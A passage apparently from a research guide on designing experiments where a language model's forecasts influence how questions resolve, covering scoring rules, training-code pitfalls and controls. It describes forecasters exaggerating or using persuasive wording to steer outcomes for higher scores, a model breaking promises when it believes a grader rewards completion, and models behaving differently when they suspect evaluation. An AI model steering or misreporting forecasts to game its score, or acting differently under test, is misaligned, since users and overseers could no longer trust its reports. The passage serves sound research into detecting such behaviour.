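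An answerer can have real influence even if the simulated actors don't behave like people. If 100 oddly behaved residents raise the chance of approval by 3 points whenever the forecast rises by 10 points, the answerer has a slope of 0.3 and can learn to use it. Resemblance matters when the experimenter wants to draw conclusions about human readers. Those conclusions are also harder to draw if the models recognize the experiment. Several of the more capable models tested by Saxena and colleagues could identify the original human experiment from its instructions, and Gemini-3-Flash sometimes referred to a price formula that was not in its prompt.

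Lack of variety among the simulated actors causes trouble for either purpose. A hundred copies of one model may all change their behaviour at the same forecast, producing a sudden jump where a mixed population would have produced a gradual change.

### When actors react at a cut-off

When actors' response jumps at a threshold, there may be no accurate answer. In the hospital example, patients get extra care if their stated risk is above 0.5, which cuts their chance of readmission from 0.7 to 0.2. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* gives a more extreme example, in which policy makers impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases is above one half. The cases never occur with distancing and always occur without it.

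The quadratic score still has a best answer when no answer is accurate. In the hospital example, the best answer is 0.5, which scores 0.75 whatever happens to the patient. An experimenter who sees 0.5 might conclude that the model knows nothing about readmissions, when it has found the answer that scores best under the staff's rule.

Moving the cut-off changes what happens to the patient. If staff act only when the stated risk is above 0.6, the best-scoring answer is 0.6, so the patient gets no extra care and has a 0.7 chance of readmission. If the cut-off is 0.4, the best-scoring answer is just above 0.4, so the patient gets the care and the chance falls to 0.2. The patient's health isn't part of the score in either case. The best-scoring answer falls on whichever side of the cut-off allows a better combination of accuracy and predictability.

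Giving the actors different cut-offs removes the jump. Suppose each patient has one nurse, and the nurses' cut-offs are spread evenly over some interval. As the stated risk rises through the interval, more nurses arrange the care, and the actual risk falls in a straight line.

| Nurses' cut-offs | Slope within the interval | Accurate answer |
|---|---|---|
| All at 0.5 | Jump | None |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | −2.5 | 0.49 |
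| 0.3 to 0.7 | −1.25 | 0.48 |
| 0 to 1 | −0.5 | 0.47 |

The reachable range is 0.5 in every row, since the actual risk always runs from 0.7 down to 0.2. Changing the width of the interval therefore changes the slope but not the range, which none of the earlier dials can do. Slopes steeper than −1 need care during training, because if a model repeatedly moves its answer to the risk that its last answer produced, its answers swing back and forth by more each time instead of settling at 0.48 or 0.49.

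The experimenter can also change the question to ask for both the risk with extra care and the risk without it. An answerer can then accurately say 0.2 and 0.7, whatever the staff decide. Suppose we know what affects what, but not how strongly or in which direction. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* proves that we can then be sure an accurate answer exists only if the answer can affect the event solely through the condition in the question.

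Even then, the accurate answer may not earn the best score. An honest answerer averages 0.84 on patients who receive the care and 0.79 on those who don't, because readmission is more predictable at the 0.2 risk that patients have with care. If staff compare the two forecasts before deciding, the answerer can gain by overstating the risk without care, and nobody will check that number once the patient has received the care. The same paper proves that ordinary proper scoring rules cannot in general prevent this kind of misreporting.

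Before training, the experimenter should therefore calculate how the actors respond to each answer on a fine grid, and set aside any question for which no answer is accurate. These questions can still be useful in a separate test of whether a model moves to the side of the cut-off that scores better.

### Keeping the slope from moving

Simulated actors are attractive mainly because the answerer can work out its influence from a description, without a formula or long trial and error. People can use this kind of information. In *Overreaction in Expectations with Endogenous Feedback*, Linta (2026) asked people to forecast a changing number and told them whether their average forecast would affect it. Some groups had no influence, and others had a slope of −0.5. Both read too much into the latest value, but participants who knew that higher forecasts would lower the outcome did so less. In Linta's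 model of the results, this improvement appears only if forecasters take their influence into account.

The corresponding weakness is that the slope may change after the experimenter has measured it, even if the experimenter changes nothing. An answerer that explains its probability in a paragraph can learn which phrases make residents trust it. In the letter-writing example, raising trust from 0.4 to 0.6 increases the slope from 0.3 to 0.45, which raises the best-scoring answer from 0.85 to 1.

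Training may encourage this. If the answerer finds wording that raises trust to two thirds, the slope rises from 0.3 to 0.5, and the best average score on the bridge question rises from 0.799 to 0.85. Training therefore rewards persuasive wording for making steering more effective, even if residents learn nothing new about the bridge. With mixing, the model can only vary how far it exaggerates, because wording can't change α.

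The simplest protection is to pass only the number in the answer to the actors. The experimenter can then record the residents' reactions to every whole percentage from 0 to 100 before training begins, and look them up whenever the model answers. With 100 residents, that takes 10,100 calls to the actor model per question, or several times as many to average out randomness in the replies. Querying the residents during training instead would take 25,600 calls for a single step with 256 answers. The recorded reactions also provide the exact response function, so the experimenter can calculate the best-scoring answer in advance.

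Actors can cause drift as well. If residents remember earlier forecasts, they may trust the answerer less after a run of mistakes, or more after a run of forecasts that came true because residents believed them. Human forecasters also change with experience. *A Unified Model of Learning to Forecast* (Evans, Gibbs and McGough, 2025) assumes that people revise how deeply they reason about one another after seeing their errors, and experiments support its predictions about when and how fast markets settle. An experimenter who wants the answerer's influence to stay fixed should give the actors no memory between episodes and use the same version of the actor model throughout.

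These precautions remove persuasion from the experiment. An experimenter who wants to study persuasion has to show the actors the explanations and report the slope alongside the answers. It helps to run a second group of actors that sees only the numbers from the same answers. If approval rises more in the group that also reads the explanations, the wording has added influence beyond that of the numbers.

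## Making sure training passes the leverage on

An experimenter can build a council whose votes follow the forecast as intended and still train the model on a reward that never reflects the model's influence. The cause is usually a small detail in how the training code uses the outcome when it adjusts the model. On the bridge question, with a baseline of 0.7 and a slope of 0.3, one common choice leads to an answer of 0.70 and another to 0.85.

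### Fixed labels and obtained scores

Suppose the model answers r, and the computer draws the council's vote y with the mixing formula. The training code then works out which small change to r would raise the score, 1 − (r − y)².

Ordinary supervised learning treats y as a fixed label. With y held still, the score changes at a rate of 2(y − r) as r rises. The average vote is q = 0.7 + 0.3(r − 0.7), so the average push on the answer is

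2(q − r) = −1.4(r − 0.7).

Training pushes the answer down when it is above 0.7 and up when it is below, so the answer settles at 0.7. The votes depended on the forecasts throughout, but the calculation treated each vote as fixed when varying the answer, so it left that dependence out.

Training that rewards the score actually obtained has a second push. Raising r also raises the chance of a yes vote, by 0.3 per unit. A yes vote scores 1 − (1 − r)² and a no vote scores 1 − r², a difference of 2r − 1, so the second push is 0.3(2r − 1). The total is

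−1.4(r − 0.7) + 0.3(2r − 1) = 0.68 − 0.8r,

which is zero at 0.85, the best-scoring answer found earlier for this slope.

| Answer | Chance of approval | Push with fixed labels | Push through the vote | Total push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.700 | 0 | +0.12 | +0.12 |
| 0.75 | 0.715 | −0.07 | +0.15 | +0.08 |
| 0.80 | 0.730 | −0.14 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| 0.85 | 0.745 | −0.21 | +0.21 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.760 | −0.28 | +0.24 | −0.04 |

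The dial still affects fixed-label training. For any slope α, the push on r is −2(1 − α)(r − p), so more leverage weakens the push toward p but doesn't change p. At full leverage (α = 1) the push disappears, and a model that starts at 0.9 stays there. Its answer would look like steering, even though nothing in training rewarded it.

Training on an older model's votes introduces an error, which shrinks if the experimenter collects new votes after each full round of training. A model that starts at 0.9, for example, moves to 0.76, then 0.718, then 0.705. Stopping after the first round leaves an apparent exaggeration that more rounds would have removed.

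When people react only once a forecast passes a cut-off, fixed-label training may never settle. In an example from Hudson, an intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, this care lowers the risk from 90% to 20%. Training pushes the forecast for these patients up when it is below the cut-off and down when it is above. With small steps, about two in seven of them get the care and 70% die. The best-scoring forecast is exactly at the cut-off, as in the earlier hospital example. With that forecast, none of these patients would get the care and 90% would die.

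Training can include the second push in two ways. With mixing, the experimenter knows the formula for q, so the training code can differentiate through it. Reinforcement learning doesn't need the formula, because it uses the scores the model's answers earn. It is the usual method for training language models to forecast, but its standard form has a problem that is easy to miss.

### Several answers, one outcome

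*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* describes a typical set-up in which the model produces a group of answers to the same question, and training compares each answer's score with the group's average. *FutureWorld* (2026), an environment that trains forecasters on real events, uses a version of the quadratic score. Its formula labels each forecast by question and attempt but labels the outcome only by question, so all attempts at a question share one outcome.

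That is correct when forecasts can't affect events. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) likewise scores each forecast against the observed outcome. *AlphaBet* (2026) shows that when questions are resolved and the score is strictly proper, whatever maximises the training reward also forecasts best, as long as no information about the outcome leaks into the evidence. But an experimenter who adds a dial to such code and keeps one outcome per question will remove the leverage.

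Suppose a group contains two answers to the bridge question, 0.70 and 0.85. The vote could come from three places.

| Source of the vote | Chance of approval for 0.70 | Chance of approval for 0.85 | Average advantage of 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote, recorded in advance | 0.70 | 0.70 | −0.0225 |
| One vote, drawn using the average answer | 0.7225 | 0.7225 | −0.0158 |
| A separate vote for each answer | 0.70 | 0.745 | +0.0090 |

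The middle row is the easiest to miss, because the council does react and a log of the environment would show a slope of 0.3. But the exaggerated answer makes the vote more predictable for both answers, and this shared benefit disappears when the code subtracts the group's average score. Training settles at 0.70 whatever the size of the group. Publishing one randomly chosen answer from the group and scoring every answer against the resulting vote has the same effect.

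Each answer therefore needs its own resolution. The computer should calculate a separate chance of approval for each answer and draw a separate vote from it. If it uses simulated actors, it should run them again for each answer or look up their recorded reactions.

Separate votes add noise, since one answer may score higher by luck. The experimenter can reduce this noise by drawing one random number for the whole group and comparing it with each answer's chance of approval. The answers 0.70 and 0.85 then get different votes only when the number falls between 0.70 and 0.745. The average advantage of 0.85 is still 0.009, but detecting it takes about a fifth as many comparisons as with separate votes.

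Two other common settings can move the final answer. Many training methods divide scores by their spread within the group, which makes the strength of the learning signal depend on which forecasts the group contains. Many also penalise the model for drifting from its original behaviour, which trades forecasting score against closeness to the original model. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* leaves out both. If a model trained with either setting stops at 0.80, the cause may be the setting rather than a reluctance to exaggerate.

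### Hudson's experiments

Hudson ran the clearest comparison of training with and without credit for influence, using small neural networks. In the simulation, a decision-maker reads forecasts about eight possible actions and chooses one, favouring those with the best predicted results. Each action can lead to any of eight outcomes. A randomly generated network determines the true probabilities, which depend on eight background variables. Only the forecast for the chosen action is scored.

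As with the hospital staff who compare two forecasts before deciding, this gives the forecaster a reason to steer the decision-maker away from unpredictable actions. Hudson gives an example from earlier work by Othman and Sandholm, in which one action has a 50% chance of a good result and another has a 25% chance. An honest forecaster averages −0.69 under the logarithmic score, because the decision-maker picks the first action. If the forecaster claims that the first action has only a 20% chance, the decision-maker picks the second, whose result is easier to predict, and the average score rises to −0.56.

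In the first experiment, the training code differentiated through the decision-maker's choice, so training accounted for the full effect of the network's forecasts on that choice. Forecasts for the chosen actions improved more than under any other method. Accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results levelled off early. Hudson explains that the problem is self-reinforcing. Once a forecast for some action is badly wrong, the forecaster does better if nobody chooses that action, so training works against corrections that would make the action more attractive.

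The same experiment tested zero-sum scoring, in which each forecaster's score is its accuracy minus its rival's on the same outcome. Making the outcome more predictable raises both forecasters' accuracy equally, so neither score changes. One version set the network against an identical copy of itself. Another randomly switched off parts of the network to produce two slightly different forecasts. In both versions, accuracy rose across all the actions, and the decision-maker's results kept improving.

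A second experiment began with networks that had already learned to steer. Blocking the gradient through the decision-maker's choice, which treats that choice as fixed, reduced the steering. Competition against an identical copy worked about as well, since the two methods make nearly the same adjustments. Competition between slightly different forecasts reduced steering faster and by more than blocking the gradient.

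Hudson's remedy uses the same subtraction as the shared-outcome trap. Comparing several answers on one vote puts them in a zero-sum contest, so a developer who wants an honest forecaster might do it deliberately. But an experimenter studying what an answerer learns from leverage has to avoid it.

### Steering that nobody trained directly

Blocking the direct reward does not guarantee honesty. Hudson lists four routes by which steering could still arise:

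- The model may search through possible forecasts and choose the one with the highest expected score, because developers built it that way or because it learned to.
- Selection may favour models that steer, for instance when developers copy the best performers or customers choose between competing products.
- A model trained only on historical data may start to steer when it knows that its forecasts can affect events.
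- Developers may create powerful models by some process other than gradient-based training.

An experimenter can select for exaggeration by accident. Suppose they train ten models on fixed labels and keep the one that scores best with a reacting council. Near 0.70, each percentage point of exaggeration adds about 0.001 to the average score, so this choice favours models that happen to exaggerate. Choosing between the models on questions with no leverage avoids the problem.

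*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studied an early version of this, using two small tests of whether a learner exploits its influence on its own future data. In the first, the learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be zero in the next round, so the learner can accept a larger error now to make its next task easier.

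The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting always scores half a point more in the current round, but cooperating adds a full point to the next one. A learner that always defects gets −0.5 per round, and one that always cooperates gets 0. The researchers set the learning algorithm to count only the current reward, so it should have defected.

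Plain gradient-based learners almost always passed both tests, meaning that they ignored their influence on later rounds. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Although the scoring formula was the same, learners now often failed, especially in large populations with frequent copying.

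Part of the explanation is that copying can reward results over a longer period than a single learning step. But learners also failed when copying took place after every step and used only the latest reward. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so it is already receiving the benefit when the algorithm compares scores. A control experiment with Q-learning, which estimates the average reward of each action, supports this. Q-learning also counted only the current reward and involved no copying, yet in three of five runs it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time.

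Krueger and colleagues then moved the learners between copies of the environment, so that the benefit of one learner's action went to another. In most settings, this brought failures close to the level of plain learners. It did not work in their simulated news recommender, where population-based training had made users' interests change faster and further.

These systems were tiny, and the dilemma player's whole strategy was a single number, but they are still a useful warning about simulated councils that remember past forecasts. An experimenter can block credit for influencing today's vote while still letting training reward influence on tomorrow's, particularly if the training process also selects between models.

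### Training under leverage, or only testing under it

The dial has to meet different requirements in two kinds of experiment. In one, researchers train a model under leverage to learn what a reward for influence teaches it. In the other, they test an already trained model to see what it does when its answers can affect how questions resolve, which corresponds to Hudson's route from historical data to real influence.

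In a one-off test, the council votes after the model has answered, so the vote can't affect the answer. Replacing the council with a dummy would produce the same forecasts, as long as the model received the same description. The environment's actual slope matters for measuring harm, but only the model's beliefs about the slope can change its answer. A model could try to infer its influence from earlier forecasts and votes in its prompt, but it would need hundreds of examples to detect a slope of 0.3.

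Combining the two kinds of experiment can reveal why a model exaggerates. Suppose the experimenter trains one model on fixed labels and another on obtained scores at a slope of 0.3, then tests each after telling it that the slope is 0 or 0.3. A model that exaggerates might have picked up the habit in training, or it might be working out the best-scoring answer from the slope it was just told.

| Training | Slope stated in the test | Answer from habit | Answer from working out the score |
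|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed labels | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Fixed labels | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Obtained scores | 0 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Obtained scores | 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The two explanations differ only in the middle rows. An experimenter who trains and tests at the same slope will never see those rows. If a model trained on obtained scores still answers 0.70 in the last row, it needs a further check, because training may have been too short, particularly if live episodes were rare.

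### Telling the model, or instilling the belief

The simplest way to set believed leverage is to state it in the prompt: "The council reads this forecast. Each 10-point rise in it raises the chance of approval by 3 points." Mixing can make this statement true, but, as already mentioned, the statement makes the question look like an exercise.

Telling a model something in its prompt works less reliably when the statement is false or the model suspects a test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models serve the automated grader that scores them or the people who use and build them. The researchers conveyed the grader's preferences through synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that treat a claim as true. They avoided stating the preferences in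 the prompt because the model might disbelieve them or act on what it thought the evaluator wanted.

Instilled beliefs can change a model's behaviour a great deal. In one experiment, the models came from a training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. One copy of each model read documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task and the company's leadership wanted honesty, and another copy read documents with these preferences reversed. A late version broke an explicit promise to finish a coding task 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

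A leverage experiment could copy this design. One copy of the answerer would read documents in which the council follows its forecasts and ignores a rival system's, and the other would read documents in which the council does the reverse. Both sets would mention forecasts and votes equally often, because documents can have side effects. In the early o3 version, both sets reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate, probably by drawing attention to honesty. The documents should also describe only what the council does with forecasts. If they showed AI systems exaggerating, the answerer might imitate the exaggeration.

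Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times, and in some tasks the models seldom recalled facts that they could state when asked directly. A model trained this way that answers 0.70 may be honest, or it may not have thought of its influence at all. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that documents work best when they agree with one another and state the claim directly, and that the apparent credibility of their sources matters much less. This suggests that every document about a dial should state the same slope in plain terms.

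Each setting of the dial would need its own fine-tuned model. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to avoid this by training a single model to believe whatever fact appears inside a special tag in its prompt. On simple questions, the original model acted on a new false fact without mentioning its source 9% of the time, compared with 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. The trained model could also use a fact several steps removed from the question. For example, it might be told that New York is Canada's capital and lies in the Himalayas, then have to estimate the capital's altitude. An answerer has to reason similarly to get from a slope to the forecast that scores best.

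These beliefs gave way under challenge more easily than beliefs from separate fine-tuning. A leverage experiment also faces a more direct difficulty, because leverage is a fact about the model's own situation. Sutradhar and Roger do not claim that their model believed such facts, since it might only have been going along with the tag. In their first trials with facts of this kind, the tag was not clearly better than an ordinary system prompt. Their small models often acted as if they believed the ordinary prompt anyway, so for models of that size a plain statement of the slope may work just as well.

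An instilled belief may also fail to control what the model learns afterwards. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating on training tasks as compatible with good behaviour. The model then endorsed this view when asked directly, in related tasks and in debate. They then used reinforcement learning to teach it to cheat, hoping the belief would stop it from becoming harmful in other ways. It became more harmful than models that had learned to cheat without reading the documents. Stating the same idea in the prompt during training did prevent the harm.

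Documents that created a new association worked better. After reading that models which cheat prefer to judge actions by their consequences, the model shifted towards such judgements once it learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny conclude that, at the scale they tested, documents can add an association that later training follows but can't reliably override an existing one. They tested one model in one training environment.

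A claim that a particular council reads a particular system's forecasts is probably new to the model, so it may carry over into later training. But a claim that nobody acts on published forecasts contradicts much of the model's training data, so it may change the model's statements without changing what it learns. An experimenter who trains a model with leverage should therefore state the slope in the prompt of every training episode, and instill beliefs only when testing finished models.

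## Checking that the dial does what it says

A prompt that states a slope of 0.3 is accurate only if the chance of approval moves by that much. A bug in the code or an unexpected reaction from the residents can make it inaccurate. Even with the right slope, a plot of exaggeration against leverage means little if something else changed along with leverage. Most of the checks need no trained model, so the experimenter can run them before training.

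### Scripted answers

The model's own forecasts are a poor guide to the slope. A good forecaster says 0.9 about projects that the council will probably approve and 0.2 about projects that it will probably reject, so approvals track forecasts even if nobody reads them. The experimenter should therefore take the model out and send in scripted answers, tossing a coin to decide whether each question gets 0.2 or 0.8. The two groups of questions then differ only by chance, apart from the answer, and

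realised slope = (approval rate after 0.8 − approval rate after 0.2) / 0.6.

In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) used the same logic to measure a search engine's influence. They rearranged results at random and compared what people clicked.

The number of episodes needed for each scripted answer is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [q₁(1 − q₁) + q₂(1 − q₂)] / (q₂ − q₁)²,

where q₁ and q₂ are the chances of approval after the two answers. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which statisticians call 80% power. Near even odds, each q(1 − q) is about 0.25. A slope of 0.1 separates the approval rates by 0.06, so the experimenter needs about 1,090 episodes per answer. A slope of 0.05 halves the gap and quadruples the number, to about 4,360.

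Detecting a slope takes fewer episodes than measuring it precisely. With 1,090 episodes per answer, the estimate's margin of error is about ±0.07, so a true slope of 0.1 could easily come out as 0.04 or 0.16. Narrowing the margin to ±0.02 takes about 13,300 episodes per answer.

Simulated outcomes require far fewer runs, because the experimenter can compare the calculated chances of approval instead of the votes. With mixing, the computer gives q exactly, so a few episodes are enough to catch a mistake in the formula. In the example of the 1,000 letter-writing residents, some noise remains because the number of letters varies. If each resident has about a 50% chance of writing, about 27 runs per answer will detect a slope of 0.1.

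Comparing two scripted answers measures only the average slope between them. If the residents' campaign starts above 0.8, comparing 0.2 with 0.8 will miss it. A second round should use answers across the whole permitted range, including the honest answer and values close to 0 and 1. It should also use the full cast of actors, because Rodemann and colleagues show that a small sample can mislead. In their worst case, the people in the sample fulfil a prediction while the wider population defeats it.

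The scripted answers should then go through the training code, to check that the reward reflects the influence. On the bridge question at a slope of 0.3, an answer of 0.85 should earn 0.009 more reward on average than an answer of 0.70. If it earns about 0.016 less, the code is probably scoring both answers against one shared vote. Detecting the 0.009 advantage takes about 12,000 pairs of answers with separate votes, or 2,600 if each pair shares a random number. The check takes very little compute because no language model has to run.

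### Two kinds of zero, and a sham

At the dial's lowest setting, the slope is 0 and the prompt says so. Both the reward and the stated number therefore differ from the 0.3 setting. To separate their effects, a second zero-slope setting keeps the 0.3 prompt word for word but sets the actual slope to 0. If models exaggerate as much here as at a real slope of 0.3, the prompt's sentence about the council is enough to cause the exaggeration, and the reward for influence has added nothing.

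A sham setting tests whether simply having readers changes the forecast. The experimenter sends the forecast to actors who cannot affect the outcome, such as the council of a neighbouring town, and states in the prompt that they have no vote. A model's forecasts might be bolder when they have an audience simply because published forecasts in its training text were bold. They would then be exaggerated in the sham setting too, and only the extra exaggeration in the live settings could come from leverage. If the actors are simulated, those in the sham setting should read and respond in the same way as those in the live settings, but a program should discard their letters.

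It also helps to train two separate batches of models at a slope of 0, so that any difference between them must be noise. *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2017) describes a study that did the same with search results, using a control account set up identically to another. If the two batches' average answers differ by 0.03, a difference of 0.03 between slopes of 0 and 0.2 is no evidence of steering.

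Every setting should use several paraphrases of the prompt, drawn at random, so that the result doesn't depend on one wording. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of their opponents in games that allowed cheating. They used three paraphrases of each description, plus a control with no description. For most models, the description changed the cheating rate by less than one standard error. With only one wording per description, an experimenter could easily have mistaken a quirk of phrasing for an effect.

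### What has to stay still

**Difficulty.** Roth and colleagues also varied the difficulty of three puzzles, for example by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle. Most of the five models cheated more as the puzzles got harder. If the high-leverage questions are also harder, the plot will rise for that reason alone. In forecasting, mistakes can also look like steering, because every error adds to the absolute shift |r − p| as if it were an exaggeration. A model that isn't steering but makes random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 has an average shift of 0.08, which is more than the 0.067 that steering would produce on the bridge question at a slope of 0.2. The remedy is to use the same questions at every setting and to measure the signed shift, which is positive for movement towards the likelier outcome and negative for movement away from it, so that random errors mostly cancel.

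At a slope of 0.2, the best-scoring answer is 0.033 above a baseline of 0.6 and 0.1 above a baseline of 0.8. If the base rates at one setting happen to be more one-sided, a score-maximiser will exaggerate up to three times as much there. Under mixing, using the same questions at every setting prevents this. With simulated actors, the baseline can still change between settings, so the experimenter has to repeat the no-forecast run at each one.

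**Episode length.** Adding simulated residents usually adds text, and a model that reasons for longer has more chances to work out that exaggerating is to its advantage. Wording alone can also change how much work a model does on the same task. In *Does Task Framing Change How Claude Code Works?* (2026), a coding agent took 4.8 turns to repair a training program under a plain instruction and 5.7 when told that its code would train a new model and that nobody would review it, though it found the same fix every time. The experimenter should keep the prompt length and the limit on reasoning the same at every setting. The experimenter should also log how long the model actually reasons, but correcting for this could remove part of the effect under study, because leverage may be what makes the model reason for longer.

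Each episode should also start with an empty context. When Roth and colleagues let models remember earlier games, a model that had cheated once almost always cheated again, so a setting with longer memories would show more cheating regardless of its slope.

If the prompt describes how well organised the bridge's supporters are, the model learns how the council reacts, but the description also suggests that approval is likely. The model may then raise its forecast because approval seems likely rather than because its forecast has influence. The prompts for every setting, including zero, should therefore contain the same description and differ only in one number. Where that is impossible, the experimenter can give both versions of the prompt to an untrained model, tell it that nobody will read the forecast, and check that its forecasts match.

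The standard deviation of the score for an answer of 0.9 on the bridge question falls from 0.37 with no leverage to 0.24 at full leverage, because approval becomes more certain. Models trained at high slopes therefore get a less noisy reward as well as a larger one, and may learn faster for both reasons. Rewarding the calculated average score removes the difference in noise.

Scripted answers can also cover several of these at once. Under mixing, a scripted honest answer to the bridge question should average 0.79 at every slope. If the average drifts, either the baseline has moved or the code has a fault.

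### Can the model tell the settings apart?

The model should be able to determine the slope only from a statement in the prompt. In a design with hidden live episodes, it should not be able to tell which episodes are live.

The obvious first step is to ask the model, and research on whether models recognise tests shows how to do this well. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed transcripts to twelve models and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They measured success by the chance that a model rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The best wording of the question differed between models, so Li and colleagues used a fifth of the transcripts to choose up to five questions for each model from a list of twenty. An experimenter could choose questions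 for each model in the same way, from a list that includes ones such as "Could this forecast change the vote?"

In their results, the model that produced a real-use transcript also explained 11% of the variation in how test-like the transcript seemed, and every judge rated transcripts from one Claude model as the most like real use. Regenerating up to nine of the last messages with another model did not remove the effect. So if one model writes the prompts for the low settings and another writes those for the high settings, the difference in style could reveal the dial.

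A model's denial proves little. *Evaluation Awareness*, an article from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of interactions. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models' descriptions of their own behaviour had an average correlation of 0.04 with what they did, compared with 0.53 for the average behaviour of other models.

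The experimenter should also train a classifier, a small program that predicts the setting from the prompt after the stated slope has been deleted. On 1,000 new prompts, half from each of two settings, random guessing will usually be right between 47% and 53% of the time. A higher score means that the rest of the prompt reveals the setting, and the words the classifier relies on will often show how. Matching the layout of the prompts may not be enough, because *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) found that larger models depend less on format and more on context to recognize evaluations. With an open-weight model, the experimenter can train a second classifier on the model's internal activations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers of this kind separated test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models it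 examined.

A classifier can find a clue that the model never uses. The experimenter can test whether the model uses it by removing the clue and asking again. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses this method to establish what drove a model's response. If deleting "for the council's briefing" changes the forecast while the stated slope stays the same, the phrase is affecting the result.

### Models that suspect a test

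A model may also recognise the whole experiment as a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick trial in which adding one line about a behavioural benchmark cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The previous version's rate fell only from 57% to 53%.

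Suspicion that is equal at every setting shifts the whole curve up or down, but suspicion that grows with the slope changes its shape. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, 2026) describes a quiz in which a version of o3 was told that it was being evaluated and that a high score would block its deployment. Over the course of training, the model talked more and more about being evaluated. This increase did not appear in a second version of the quiz, where a low score would block deployment. A forecaster might likewise become suspicious only when its forecasts have consequences, so the experimenter has to measure suspicion separately at each slope.

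A model's behavior may depend more on what it thinks a test is about than on whether it suspects a test. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that telling agents only that they were being evaluated had no significant effect, while naming the correct objective or a wrong one moved success rates substantially in opposite directions. The safest choice for a training experiment is probably to explain in every prompt that the council is simulated and how the score works, so the model has less to guess about, and never to mention steering. Realism matters more when testing a finished model, so the experimenter can start from real requests for forecasts. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* similarly uses records of real conversations, partly to make models less likely to notice a test.

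### Where to put the settings, and how many runs

Evenly spaced slopes waste runs because several can have the same best-scoring answer. On the bridge question, slopes of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 have best-scoring answers of 0.70, 0.80, 1, 1 and 1, so a model that maximises its score would answer the same way at the last three. The best answer rises by 0.15 as the slope goes from 0 to 0.3, then by another 0.15 as it goes from 0.3 to 0.375. Settings should be closest together in that second range, because an experimenter who tests only its two ends can't tell a steep climb from a sudden jump.

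The bend comes at a different slope for each baseline, so a good set of slopes covers several.

| Slope | Best answer, baseline 0.6 | Best answer, baseline 0.7 | Best answer, baseline 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 1 |
| 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The slope of 0.5 tests the training. Exaggeration is well rewarded at that setting, so if models still answer honestly, they may not have trained for long enough, and their honest answers at 0.2 are weak evidence about their willingness to steer. Live shares need different spacing, such as 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100%, because the number of live episodes affects how quickly a model can learn.

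Each setting needs several training runs because identical runs can start to exploit a reward at very different times and end with different results. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports the same training with three random seeds. On one measure the effects were −4.7, −7.9 and −3.9, so the largest was about twice the smallest. A related measure varied much less, with effects of −12.6, −12.5 and −13.1. Nobody can know beforehand how much a forecaster's exaggeration will vary between runs, so a pilot with three or four runs at one slope is worthwhile.

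When comparing settings, the sample size is the number of training runs. Ten thousand forecasts from one trained model measure that model precisely, but they count as a single observation of what training at that slope does. If the average results at two settings differ by one between-run standard deviation, the experimenter needs about 17 runs at each setting for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the difference is twice that size, six runs at each are enough.

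### When nobody can randomise the answers

A hospital can't issue random risk forecasts to measure their effect, because patients could be harmed. But it may have records of past cases that include the information the model received, its prediction and the outcome. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* shows when such records are enough to determine how the predictions influenced the outcomes.

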